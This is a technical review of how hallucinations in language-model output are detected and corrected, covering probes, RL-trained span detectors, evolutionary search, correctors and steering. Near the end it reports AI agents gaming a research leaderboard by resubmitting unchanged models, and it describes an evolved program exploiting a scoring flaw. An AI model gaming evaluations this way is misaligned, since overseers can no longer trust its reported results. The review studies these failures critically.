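A linear probe adds almost no computation to generating an answer, because the model computes the activations anyway. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) reports results competitive with repeated sampling for as little as one-hundredth of the computation, in tests on models with up to 405 billion parameters. The developer needs access to a model's activations, but it need not be the model that wrote the text. Obeso and colleagues' probes were usually only 0.02 to 0.04 worse when they read another model's answers, so an open model can check text from a closed one with an extra pass.

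Training data matters more than the probe's design suggests. Probes trained only on short trivia answers stayed about 0.10 behind on long text, however many examples they had. Even the best version caught only about 70% of hallucinated spans in long text while wrongly flagging 10% of correct ones. When the researchers used the probe to stop a model before it gave a doubtful answer, reducing hallucinations meaningfully also blocked about half of the correct answers. The probe shares the limits of its labels, and it wasn't specifically trained to catch statements that contradict a supplied document. Its good result on mathematics suggests that it detects some broader sign of error, though it's not clear what.

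### Training a detector to reason

A detector can also write out its reasoning before it marks spans. Su, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, found that Qwen2.5-7B had an average F1 of about 16% on RAGTruth whether or not they prompted it to reason. But reasoning helped considerably when they ran the model several times and kept the best attempt. Some attempts found the right spans, so reinforcement learning could reward them.

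During training, the model made several attempts at each text and received a reward for each attempt based on how well its spans matched the human ones. If there was no hallucination and the model marked none, the reward was 1. Otherwise, it was the F1 over characters. Suppose the only hallucination is "catering services", which has 17 characters, and the model marks "takeout options, and catering services", which has 38. Recall is 100%, but precision is only 17/38, so the extra words lower the reward from 1 to 0.62.

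The training method, GRPO, compares attempts at the same text. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. This combination favours reporting no error, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are four attempts at a clean text and four at a flawed one, and in each group two attempts mark nothing and two mark something. On the flawed text, only one attempt finds the right span.

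| Attempt | Advantage on clean text | Advantage on flawed text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks nothing | +1.00 | −0.58 | +0.21 |
| Marks something | −1.00 | +0.58 (average of +1.73 and −0.58) | −0.21 |

Half of the texts contain a hallucination, but training would still push this model towards marking nothing, because that is always right on a clean text, while marking something in a flawed text is rewarded only if the model marks the right thing. Su and colleagues observed this drift in practice, as precision stayed high while recall gradually fell.

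Halving the reward for clean texts wouldn't help, because dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the change. Su and colleagues instead halve the advantage after that step. In the example, the averages become −0.04 for marking nothing and +0.04 for marking something, which is close to neutral. The results on RAGTruth, averaged over its three tasks, show a modest benefit:

| Detector | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
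|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 54.1 | 47.0 | 50.1 |
| 7B, reinforcement learning | 64.9 | 47.3 | 54.2 |
| 7B, reinforcement learning with halved advantages | 62.9 | 51.2 | 55.9 |
| 14B, ordinary fine-tuning | 57.4 | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| 14B, reinforcement learning with halved advantages | 61.3 | 56.1 | 58.3 |
| OpenAI's o3, prompted only | 43.2 | 63.0 | 51.2 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5, prompted only | 30.0 | 71.2 | 42.2 |

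(The researchers also tried removing the division and paying less for clean texts. According to the paper's table, this raises recall and lowers precision, although its text describes the opposite effect.)

Most of the improvement at 7B comes from reinforcement learning itself, and the total gain over ordinary fine-tuning shrinks from 5.8 points to 2.9 in the larger model. The comparison with o3 and GPT-5 also favours the small detectors more than it appears to, because they, unlike the general models, had learned RAGTruth's labelling conventions, including where annotators begin and end a span.

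It is also uncertain whether the written reasoning produces the verdict. In the paper's example, a description of a restaurant mentions catering services that its record doesn't list. The trained model marks the right words, but its reasoning is muddled and includes speculation about a typographical error. Su and colleagues call this reasoning "genuine, faithful, and semantically grounded", which is hard to accept. Huang, Wen and colleagues found in *RLSeek* that wrong predictions by such detectors are strongly associated with reasoning that doesn't refer explicitly to evidence in the source.

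Later work tries to make the reward easier to earn. Dong, Bai and colleagues (*SOPO*, 2026) note that the detector gets almost no reward on hard examples and that its reasoning tends to grow longer without control. They add a teacher model that knows the answer and gives indirect hints during training. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) uses a second model to generate hallucinated claims for the detector to practise on. Small models are bad at recording exactly which words they made up, so the detector earns a reward just for deciding correctly whether a claim is a hallucination.

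### Errors that a model states with confidence

Uncertainty scores and probes both rely on the language model processing a false claim differently from a true one. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, studied a case where the model may not do this. Many people with surnames ending in "-kov" were born in Russia. A model that has learned this pattern may say with complete confidence that someone with such a name was born in Russia, even if they were born elsewhere.

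To control the strength of the pattern, the researchers invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city, a university and an employer. The surname determined each attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. They trained small language models on half of the people and kept others for testing the detectors. Several uncertainty scores and a linear probe worked well at ρ = 0, but all got much worse as ρ approached 0.9. The same happened when the researchers taught the invented facts to an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model. Training models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well at high ρ, and models with up to a billion parameters did no better than smaller ones.

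Nobody knows ρ for real models, so Wang and colleagues used a substitute. They took questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and counted how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, among others, greater overlap went with higher stated confidence and more agreement among ten repeated answers. They could run the full set of detectors on two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, and most detectors barely beat guessing on the fifth of questions with the most overlap. Overlap is a loose substitute for ρ, because two things may often appear together for good reasons, but the result agrees with the controlled experiment.

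Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about a much simpler learner that fits all its training examples exactly. Each input has a label of +1 or −1. In one region, the label follows a pattern 99% of the time, so the average label for a given input is either 0.98 or −0.98. Elsewhere, the label is equally likely to be +1 or −1. With enough examples, the learner's output at new points approaches ±0.98 in the patterned region and 0 elsewhere. A detector that accepts every output whose absolute value is above a fixed threshold will therefore accept guesses about new points in the patterned region, but those guesses are right 99% of the time. The theorem shows that confidence can't separate a remembered fact from a good guess, but it doesn't show that detection fails. A developer should worry about the remaining 1%, because those errors come with the same confidence as the correct guesses.

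An evidence checker doesn't have this weakness in the same form, because a biography can contradict a guess even when the model was confident in it. The checker could still have the same bias if it relies on what it learned in training instead of the passage.

### General models as detectors

Instead of training a detector, a developer could ask a strong general model to find the errors. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, tested 14 models this way with HaluCheck, a benchmark in English and Chinese. Part of it consists of encyclopaedia passages and answers to questions, with errors inserted. Another part has transcripts of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. In one altered transcript, a database returns 5 as an author's ID and the agent reports 8.

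| Test | Best model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English text | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 |
| Chinese text | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4 |
| English agent transcripts | GPT-5.4 | 72.4 |
| Chinese agent transcripts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.6 |

Guessing would score 50%. The developers of these models have since released better ones, which may score higher. On text, locating the exact error was harder than detecting that there was one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 for locating errors in English was 73%, and it gave the right correction for 86% of the errors it located.

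The accuracies are hard to compare because models could answer "Uncertain" for half a point. GPT-5 Mini scored 65.3% on English text but was uncertain about 55.6% of the items. When it gave a definite answer, it was right 84% of the time, against 75% for GPT-5.4, which had a higher overall score. The effect is even larger on a set of descriptions of things that do not exist. In English, Gemini 3.1 Pro has a recall of 53.4% on this set and Gemini 3 Flash has 93.9%, but apparently neither accepted any of the invented descriptions as genuine. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "Uncertain" to almost all of them, while Flash usually called them hallucinations.

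The results on agents need more caution. In Chinese, the other 13 models all scored within five points of guessing. Human checkers judged only 84% of the sampled errors inserted in the Chinese transcripts to be valid, compared with about 98% in the texts, so wrong labels may explain part of the difficulty. In English, the much older Llama 3.3 70B came within two points of the best model, which suggests that something other than general ability limits the scores. Qiu and colleagues report that performance on HaluCheck correlates strongly with performance on natural hallucinations. This correlation supports using HaluCheck to rank models, but not to predict how many real errors they would catch.

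Reasoning before answering helped the five Qwen3 models on text, and web search generally helped more. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on 5,000 pairs of correct and altered examples raised their scores on HaluCheck but lowered them on English text and agent transcripts from other benchmarks. A developer who trains a detector on inserted errors will probably see similar gains and losses.

### Which design to use

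When the source is available, as the museum's notice is, an evidence checker is the natural choice, because the £12 price is missing from the notice however confident the model is in it. A small entailment model suits a service that handles many short documents. A detector trained to reason is worth the extra computation when users need to see the exact words at fault and there are enough labelled spans to train it.

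For answers a model gives from memory, a probe is the most sensible default if the developer can read the model's activations and has labelled long answers. It takes little enough computation to run on every token, and developers can also use its score as a training reward. Semantic entropy is better suited to short answers in a field with no labelled examples. A detector with web search makes sense when a confident mistake would have serious consequences, as in a legal filing, and a delay is acceptable. Prompting a general model is a reasonable start for agent transcripts, since there is little natural data to train on, but people still need to review its verdicts. Automated search can find other detectors to choose from.

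A probe could screen every claim and send only the doubtful ones to a slower evidence checker. This would save most of the computation needed to check every claim, but errors that the model states with confidence would never reach the checker. Claims with serious consequences should therefore go to the checker whatever the probe's score.

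## Searching for detectors automatically

Researchers designed the uncertainty scores described so far by hand, choosing which numbers to take from a language model and how to combine them. A developer with labelled claims can instead give this work to a second language model, which writes many candidate detectors and builds on those that score best. This approach is called evolutionary search. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve popularised it in 2025 as a way of finding new algorithms. In *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues (2026) used it to design hallucination detectors, and they know of no earlier attempt to do so.

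### How the search works

Each candidate detector is a short Python program. It takes values that Llama 3.1 8B computes while processing a claim, such as the probability of each token, and returns a single uncertainty score. The first candidate is sequence probability, the product of the token probabilities.

In each round, the second language model receives a prompt with the task, the available inputs, some design advice, and one to four earlier programs with their scores. It then writes two new programs. The system scores them by their AUROC on labelled claims from PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and adds them to the pool. Most searches last 500 rounds and produce 1,000 programs. One search takes about a day on two GPUs with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, or costs about $50 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

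To choose the examples for the next prompt, the system discards the weaker programs and draws from the rest with probability

p(program) ∝ exp(score / T)

The temperature T controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If two programs have AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.70, the better one is 7.4 times as likely to be drawn when T is 0.02, but only 1.2 times as likely when T is 0.2. A low temperature therefore refines the current best program, while a high one keeps more variety in the pool. Variety was hard to maintain because the models often wrote the same idea twice, so the researchers asked for only two programs per round.

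### Gains on claims from other datasets

Seleznyov and colleagues ran 20 searches with gpt-oss-120B and 10 with Claude models. From each Claude search, they took the three programs that did best on separate PopQA claims. They tested these 30 programs on nine datasets of short claims, eight of which were not used in the search.

| Detector | Average AUROC | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.687 | – |
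| Best reported program from gpt-oss-120B | 0.708 | 3.1% |
| Claude programs: lowest of 30 | 0.710 | 3.3% |
| Claude programs: 15th of 30 | 0.719 | 4.7% |
| Claude programs: highest of 30 | 0.734 | 6.7% |

The paper reports a gain of "up to 6.7%", which is the result for the program that did best on the test data. A developer has to choose a program before seeing those results, so the middle-ranked program's gain of 4.7% is a fairer expectation. The gain looks real, since even the lowest-ranked of the 30 programs did significantly better than sequence probability on five datasets, with two ties and two losses. It also doesn't come only from PopQA, where the best program scored 0.83 against 0.74 for sequence probability. Without PopQA, that program's average gain is still about 0.04. Its scores on individual datasets ranged from 0.99 on Cities to 0.53 on X-Fact, which is barely better than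 guessing.

The comparison favours the evolved programs in one respect. Seleznyov and colleagues call them unsupervised, but the search used PopQA's labels to select the programs, including the constants inside each one. None of the hand-designed scores used these labels. A linear probe trained on them would be a fairer comparison, but the study leaves out supervised detectors. It therefore shows that search can improve on sequence probability, but doesn't test whether search is the best use of labelled claims.

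The gain also nearly disappeared on a different task. In selective prediction, a system withholds the answers it is least sure of, so a better uncertainty score should improve the quality of the answers that remain. The researchers tested this on translations, summaries and answers to questions, using a scale on which 0 is random withholding and 100 is perfect withholding. Sequence probability scored 54.4. The best program transferred from the claims task scored 54.5, although it had ranked last of the 30 on that task. The program that had ranked first scored 54.3. New searches guided by labels for selective prediction reached 54.6, matching the best hand-designed method.

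### What the programs compute

The best Claude program computes a weighted sum of 36 features of a claim, and no single feature dominates. The prompt asked for at most three features. The programs from gpt-oss-120B kept to this limit, but those from Claude typically had between 10 and 30.

Claude's formulas did better than the simpler ones on unseen datasets, even though formulas with so many adjustable weights often fit their training data too closely. To test whether the specific weights mattered, Seleznyov and colleagues kept the 36 features and fitted new weights with logistic regression. The new weights had a correlation of −0.23 with the evolved ones but worked about as well. The researchers conclude that the evolved weights generalise slightly better. Their figures for the eight other datasets don't clearly support this, since the regression was about 0.01 worse for the best program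 and about 0.01 better for the 15th. The features were probably the useful product of the search. A developer also can't infer much from any one weight, even though the whole program is open to inspection.

The search made little use of the model's activations. In tests on PopQA with gpt-oss-120B, programs that could read more of the model's token probabilities reached 0.783. Programs with access to activations stayed at 0.741, the same as sequence probability, because they computed only crude summaries such as the average distance between neighbouring tokens. A linear probe extracts much more information from the same activations, but it does so by fitting thousands of weights, which a language model can't sensibly write into a short program.

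### Token position and the phrasing of claims

Several of the gpt-oss-120B programs depend on where in a claim the improbable tokens fall. Two give later tokens exponentially more weight. Another checks whether the probabilities decline from the beginning of the claim to the end.

An invented example shows how this can help or mislead. Suppose each word is one token, and in the false claim "Curie won the physics prize in 1905" the year has a log probability of −5 and every other word has −1. A plain average gives an uncertainty of 11/7, or 1.6. If each token instead counts twice as much as the one before, the year has 64 of the 127 units of weight and the uncertainty rises to 3.0. If the claim is reworded as "In 1905 Curie won the physics prize", with the same probabilities, the year has only 2 units and the uncertainty falls to 1.1. A claim with no improbable word would score 1.0, so the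 error barely raises the score.

Favouring late tokens makes sense. The first words of a claim are hard to predict whether or not it is true, because a claim could be about anything. By the last words, most of the context is in place, so a low probability is more likely to mean that something is wrong. But short claims written for tests also tend to end with the fact in question, as in Azaria and Mitchell's "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Some of the nine datasets also contain statements generated by rule. If those statements end the same way, good results on eight unseen datasets can't show whether the programs respond to falsehood or to the usual word order.

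The results on selective prediction suggest that word order is the explanation. The position-based programs scored between 50.4 and 52.5, clearly below sequence probability's 54.4. This evidence isn't decisive, because the texts were also longer and the task rewarded finer distinctions of quality. A more direct test would be to reword the claims so that the doubtful fact comes first and score them again.

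### The luckiest of 1,000 candidates

Searching through many candidate detectors inflates the best one's score even if none of them relies on a shortcut. An AUROC measured on a limited number of claims depends partly on luck, and the candidate with the highest score is likely to have been lucky.

Suppose 1,000 candidates are equally good and their measurement errors are independent and normally distributed. A given candidate scores more than z standard errors too high with probability 1 − Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 1 in 1,000 at z = 3.09, so on average one candidate will score more than 3.09 standard errors too high. The expected error of the highest scorer is slightly larger, 3.24 standard errors, because its error is sometimes far above 3.09.

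For sequence probability on PopQA's test claims, Seleznyov and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.727 to 0.754, which implies a standard error of about 0.007. A search that used a similar number of claims would overstate its winner by these amounts:

| Equally good candidates | Expected error of the best (standard errors) | Expected error in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.011 |
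| 100 | 2.51 | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.022 |

A search could thus appear to improve on its starting point by 0.022 without having found anything better. In practice, the effect is smaller because evolved programs are variations on one another and tend to get the same claims right by chance. If the errors of every pair of candidates have correlation r, the expected overestimate is multiplied by √(1 − r). With r = 0.9, the best score of 1,000 candidates would be about one standard error too high.

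A fresh test set removes this bias, because luck on the old claims doesn't carry over to new ones. Here, the best Claude program scored 0.84 on the PopQA claims that guided the search and 0.83 on the test claims, so luck on the first set contributed little. But the headline figure is the best test score among 30 programs, which brings some of the bias back. If the programs were equally good and independent, the bias would be about two standard errors. A fresh test set also won't reveal that a program relies on a shortcut such as word order if people wrote the new claims in the same style as the old ones.

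### How much depends on the number of runs

Luck also affects whole searches, since two runs with identical settings can end with very different programs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, measured this by running three search strategies 40 times each, for 200 rounds per run. None of their five tasks involved hallucinations, but the search procedure is similar.

The strategy that looked best often depended on the number of runs. On a task about planning data transfers between computers, the strategy EvoX came last of the three in a typical single run, but first when each strategy could keep its best result from 40 runs. On a scheduling task, another strategy, AdaEvolve, stopped benefiting from more rounds after 40, so further runs would have been a better use of the budget. Oved and colleagues recommend reporting how the best score changes with both the number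 of runs and their length.

By this standard, 30 searches is a respectable number for Seleznyov and colleagues' main result but too few for some of their comparisons between models. For instance, they report that longer programs scored better when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them but not when its successor, Opus 4.6, did. The ten Claude searches were divided among five models, so each model had only about two.

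Oved and colleagues also found that repeating a search makes it more likely to expose flaws in the scoring. In their scheduling task, the goal was an efficient order for 100 transactions, but the scoring code never checked that the schedule included all of them. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled only one transaction and scored more than four times as high as any earlier result. Only two of the 40 AdaEvolve runs found this trick, so someone who ran the search once would probably have missed it. A search for detectors has a similar weakness, because a detector can raise its score by using any regularity that separates the true claims from the false ones, even one unrelated to truth.

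### Searching for a way to train the model itself

A search can also look for training methods that make a language model hallucinate less. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a project at Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten tasks, each aimed at a different unwanted behaviour. One task was to stop Llama 3.2 3B from making statements that its source did not support.

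Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a training method, used it to train Llama for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and posted the result to a shared leaderboard. The agents had the names of the benchmarks but could not see the test questions or use text from stronger models as training data.

The agents optimised five benchmark scores. Two came from RAGTruth and a version of it with several turns of conversation. On RAGTruth, a trained detector judged whether Llama's answers kept to the source, and a second check made sure that they were still useful. The other three came from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims to check against documents. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

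closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Llama's baseline on RAGTruth was 0.577, so a rise to 0.70 would close 29% of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of the five fractions, and it is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closed 40% of the gap on four benchmarks and none of it on the fifth would score 0, whereas its ordinary average would be 32%.

The agents' methods raised the overall score, and the model trained with the top method also beat the untrained model on SummEdits, a benchmark the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues chose this method by its leaderboard rank, not its SummEdits result, so the comparison avoids the selection effect. SummEdits tests whether a model can tell if a summary is consistent with a document, so the result is good evidence that Llama became better at checking claims, but weaker evidence that its own writing contained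 fewer unsupported ones. An audit with simulated conversations is closer to ordinary use, and there the trained models did better on almost all of the ten behaviours and conversation lengths.

Scores on a test of following instructions fell after the fixes for all ten behaviours, by between 9.5 and 12 points for hallucination and four others. Anthropic's summary of the project nevertheless describes the fixes as working "without degrading capabilities". The methods passed the capability check because it used only 200 prompts and could not reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. But a fall for all ten behaviours is hard to attribute to chance, so the fix for hallucination probably makes Llama somewhat worse at doing what users ask.

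Some agents tried to exploit the selection effect by resubmitting an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 submissions across all tasks as cheating, and 26 of these were such reruns. Only one of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

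The project also tested what happens when a single benchmark guides the search. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a blog post by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes agents working on a different problem, hidden instructions in a model's input. Their method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark they optimised, but only 2.0% on one related benchmark, and it made the model worse on another (−11.9%). The detectors guided by PopQA alone transferred much better, perhaps because a short formula over token probabilities can't adapt to one dataset as closely as a model with two billion parameters can. Even so, a developer searching for a detector should score candidates on several datasets whose claims are phrased differently, and keep at least one more for a single final test.

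## Training a corrector

A detector's score doesn't include the right answer, so a corrector has to find it elsewhere or withdraw the claim. It also has to handle the detector's false alarms, because editing a true claim can make it false.

### Replacing, retracting or leaving a claim

When the corrector is a general language model, the developer can list its options in the prompt. *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (2026) prompts the model to correct a flagged claim if the input contradicts it, keep it if the input directly supports it, and remove it if there is no way to verify or replace it. The model must not add details, and it may change other claims only as needed to keep the text coherent.

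Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared three kinds of repair on 916 answers from RAGTruth that a trained detector had flagged. They split the answers into 7,926 claims and had a language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, estimate the probability that the source supported each one. The estimate was below 0.5 for 3,014 claims. One version of the system deleted all of these claims, another tried to replace each one with the closest matching piece of the source, and a third had a smaller model rewrite each one. The system then checked each replacement against the source and deleted the claim if no replacement passed.

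In one case, the source says a woman could go to prison for 15 years, and the answer adds that police arrested her on March 26. Deletion removes the whole claim, while rewriting drops the date and keeps the possible 15-year prison term. Substitution can go badly wrong, as when it replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambience with a complaint about its menu.

| Repair | Claims kept | Answers judged to contain a hallucination (Qwen) | Same, judged by Llama 3.1 70B |
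|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% |
| Substitute source text | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% |

Deletion scores best on this measure, but partly because a shorter answer has less in it to flag, and an empty answer would score 0%. The percentages are also unreliable, since the Qwen judge flagged hallucinations in 74% of the answers that RAGTruth's human annotators had marked as clean. The ranking is more reliable because a third judge produced the same one.

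The system also changed 83.5% of those clean answers. At the threshold of 0.5, only 40% of the claims it flagged overlapped with an error the annotators had marked, so most of the flagged claims probably needed no repair.

### Learning to edit text

The best-known early corrector is RARR, which Gao and colleagues published in 2023. It writes questions about a model's text, searches the web for answers, and edits the text where the evidence disagrees, changing as little as possible. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) points out that this approach suits closed models, because the corrector works on the finished text and needs no access to the model that wrote it. However, each repair takes several searches and calls to a large model.

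PURR, also from 2023, replaced most of those calls with a smaller trained editor. A language model inserted errors into correct text that was paired with supporting evidence, and the editor was trained to recover the original. FAVA, which Mishra and colleagues published in 2024, also used inserted errors, training a 7-billion-parameter model to find six types of factual error and edit them with the help of retrieved documents. A corrector trained only on flawed text can learn to edit every text, so it also needs examples that need no changes.

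HAD, whose training data includes such examples, takes a task and an output and, in one pass, identifies the type of error, copies the incorrect span, and writes a corrected version. Xu and colleagues scored the corrections only on the altered half of HADTest, by how many words each shared with the original correct text.

| Model | Correction F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| HAD-14B-Binary (gives no error type) | 81.9 |
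| HAD-14B | 78.0 |
| FAVA | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.4 |

These scores are weak evidence of successful repair. In the paper's opening example, a model lists BERT, GPT-2 and TF-IDF as three pre-trained language models. TF-IDF is a word-counting formula, and the reference answer has RoBERTa in its place. Of the sentence's 14 words, 13 match the reference, so leaving the error in place would give an F1 of 93%. Replacing TF-IDF with T5, also a correct answer, would give the same score. The paper doesn't report a score for unchanged text across the whole test. It also gives no correction results for the half of HADTest without hallucinations, although its breakdown by category shows that HAD-14B flagged about 14% of those texts.

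A model of this size often can't supply a missing fact from memory. Xu and colleagues added a retrieved Wikipedia passage to the input, which raised HAD-14B's F1 for detecting faulty inferences about facts from 27% to 52%. For wrong facts like the Messi example, F1 rose only from 36% to 38%. They did not test whether the passage improved the corrections.

Correction works much better when the detector already has the right answer. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks up molecular formulas and other properties in scientific databases. When a model's value disagrees with the database, the system gives the model the database value and asks it to answer again. This repaired 80% to 97% of the errors the system caught, depending on the property, and cut the error rate for molecular formulas from 22% to 4%.

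Polat and colleagues conclude that detection is the bottleneck, since the share of errors caught varied from 19% to 94%. That conclusion depends on their kind of detector, which uses the same lookup to find the error and the right answer. They also tried flagging formation energies on which the model's repeated answers disagreed, as an uncertainty score would. The share of errors caught rose from 19% to about 95%, but accuracy did not improve. This detector also flagged many correct values and could not supply the right answer, so only 46% of the flagged values were correct after the model tried again. Asking the models to criticise their own formation energies without any tools fixed 35 wrong answers but made 55 correct ones wrong.

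### Steering the model as it writes

A developer can also try to prevent the error instead of editing it afterwards. A probe's weights define a direction in the model's activations along which true and false answers tend to differ. If that direction controlled truthfulness, pushing the activations along it should turn wrong answers into right ones. This is called steering, and its simplest form replaces the activations h with

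h + αv

where v is the direction and α sets the strength and sign of the push.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tried this on seven models with between 117 million and 7 billion parameters, using 500 trivia questions. They calculated v from the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers. They added it at one layer, just before the model began its answer, and tested six strengths. Steering corrected no wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

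This result is less conclusive than it sounds. The seven models gave roughly 2,400 wrong answers, and the repair rate reportedly stayed at zero even with some randomness in word choice. Randomness should have fixed a few answers by luck, so there may have been a fault in the set-up. The paper doesn't report how often steering changed an answer, so the push could have been too weak to matter or strong enough to garble the output. The probes were also poor, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73. Roy and colleagues report that probes work above chance in the models with over a billion parameters, but their results don't show a clear threshold. The probe for the smallest model scored 0.677, slightly more than the probes for the two largest (0.660 and 0.671).

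Still, there is good reason to expect this kind of steering to fail, because a single direction learned from many questions can indicate that an answer is probably wrong but can't supply the right answer to each question. More accurate probes don't solve this. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a probe that separated hazardous from harmless medical cases with an AUROC of 0.98, but its methods could not correct the model's errors. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes recognised deliberately inserted errors with AUROCs above 0.98 but performed close to chance at predicting which of those errors would lead the model to a wrong answer. A corrector guided by such a probe could not identify which errors were worth fixing.

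Steering is more likely to work when the aim is retraction, because a model can output "I don't know" without having the missing fact. In *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues build on earlier findings that steering can reduce hallucinations. They train the effect of steering into the model, so that nobody has to steer it while it generates text.

A change in how often a model declines to answer is easy to misread. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino, ICML 2026) studied Qwen3.6-27B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features. One feature distinguished things the model knew from things it didn't with an AUROC of 0.81, but steering this feature alone did not improve the model's judgement of when to decline. Switching off 200 features together had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than switching off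 random ones. This would normally count as good evidence that the features help the model decide when to answer.

Vicentino then had a Claude model check the answers. On questions about things the tested model supposedly knew, wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77% and right answers had fallen from 8% to 0%. The rest, presumably mostly refusals, had fallen from 30% to 23%. Anyone who counted only refusals could have mistaken the drop for an improvement.

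Nielsen, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as an Anomaly*, measured how often six correction methods corrupt correct answers. They tested the methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. Some methods change the activations and others change the choice of the next token. Intervening at every token corrupted 26% to 90% of the answers that had been correct, depending on the model.

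The researchers then added a gate that allows an intervention only when a detector sees something unusual. The detector is a probabilistic circuit, a type of model that can calculate exactly how typical a set of activations is of correct answers. Their own correction method considers the eight most likely next tokens. It lowers the score of each one according to how untypical the activations would become after it:

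score(token) = log P(token) − β × S(token)

S is high when the resulting activations would be unusual, and β is close to 0 when the current activations look normal. Half of the test answers were already correct, so leaving every answer unchanged would score 50%.

| Method | Correct answers corrupted, no gate | Correct answers preserved, with gate | TriviaQA score, no gate | TriviaQA score, with gate |
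|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and colleagues' own | 53.7% | 79.3% | 49% | 72% |
| SADI (adaptive steering) | 53.7% | 78.6% | 56% | 75% |
| ITI (steering along a probe's direction) | 63.5% | 76.9% | 2% | 50% |
| Average of all six | 56.5% | 78.0% | 43% | 69% |

According to the paper's table, the corruption rate was 53.7% without the gate, although the abstract gives this as the rate with it. The gate preserved 79.3% of the correct answers, which lowered the corruption rate to about 21%. On TriviaQA, the methods did worse on average than no correction without the gate, and clearly better than no correction with it. Most of the benefit comes from leaving correct answers alone, since adaptive steering did about as well as the new method once it had the same gate.

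The examples in the appendix raise doubts about all these figures. One answer counts as corrupted because "Bechuanaland" became a paragraph explaining that Botswana was once called Bechuanaland, though that answer is still correct. Another, in which the flag of Kent became the flag of Hampshire, is a real corruption. Many of the "hallucinations" look like answers to other questions. For example, one names Henry VIII's second wife as "PARIS", and another says thalassophobia is a fear of "Jonathan Swift". Models rarely make such mistakes on their own, and these mistakes are much easier to detect than a plausible wrong name, so the gate would probably protect fewer correct answers in ordinary use.

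### The break-even point

These results suggest a simple test for whether a corrector makes text more truthful. Five rates determine the outcome:

- p is the share of claims that are false before correction.
- r is the share of false claims that the detector catches (its recall).
- f is the share of caught errors that the corrector fixes.
- q is the share of true claims that the detector wrongly flags (its false-positive rate).
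- d is the share of wrongly flagged claims that the corrector makes false.

Of all claims, a share p is false. The detector catches a fraction r of these and the corrector fixes a fraction f of what it catches, so correction removes p r f. Meanwhile, a share 1 − p is true, and correction turns (1 − p) q d of the total false. Correction therefore reduces the number of false claims only if

p r f > (1 − p) q d

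Solving for p gives the break-even error rate:

p* = q d / (r f + q d)

Suppose the detector catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of true claims. Of the claims the corrector receives, it fixes 30% of the errors but damages half of the true ones. Then r f is 0.18 and q d is 0.025, so p* is 0.025 / 0.205, or about 12%. The table shows what this corrector does to 1,000 claims.

| False before | Fixed | Made false | False after |
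|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 72 | 15 | 343 |
| 200 | 36 | 20 | 184 |
| 122 | 22 | 22 | 122 |
| 50 | 9 | 24 | 65 |
| 20 | 4 | 25 | 41 |

The same corrector removes 57 false claims from the text of a poor model and doubles the number of false claims in the text of a very good one. In practice, the rates won't stay constant. A better model's remaining errors are likely to be harder to catch and fix, which would raise the break-even point further. The formula also leaves out damage to unflagged claims, which can happen when the corrector rewrites a whole passage.

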